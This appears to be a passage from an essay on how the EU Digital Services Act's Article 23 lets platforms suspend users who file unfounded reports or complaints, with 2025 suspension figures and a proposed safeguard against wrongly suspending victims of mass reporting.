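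Under Article 23, a platform must first warn anyone who frequently files "manifestly unfounded" reports, then stop processing their reports for a reasonable period. It has to consider the number and share of their reports that were unfounded, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, what they intended. Someone with 10 bad reports out of 1,000 is therefore treated much better than someone with 10 out of 12. Ye and Steinhardt's escalating penalty, by contrast, gradually ruins the reputation of an active reporter who makes occasional mistakes.

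The very large platforms suspended people for unfounded reports only 438 times in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard. Abuse may be rare, or platforms may seldom look for it. The Act's reporting system is meant for illegal content, but platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms. The figure may therefore leave out someone who falsely reports a video for breaking TikTok's nudity rules. Suspending an account also does little to stop an attacker who has 20 spare ones.

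The same article lets platforms suspend people who file too many unfounded complaints against decisions, and they did this 1,654,304 times in the same six months. YouTube accounted for about 92% of these suspensions. Platforms need some such limit, because junk appeals use up reviewers' time just as junk reports do. But a victim of mass reporting may have to file dozens of appeals in a week. If the platform wrongly rejects them as unfounded, it can then suspend the victim's right to complain as well. Having a different reviewer recheck a few of the rejected appeals before each suspension would reduce that risk.
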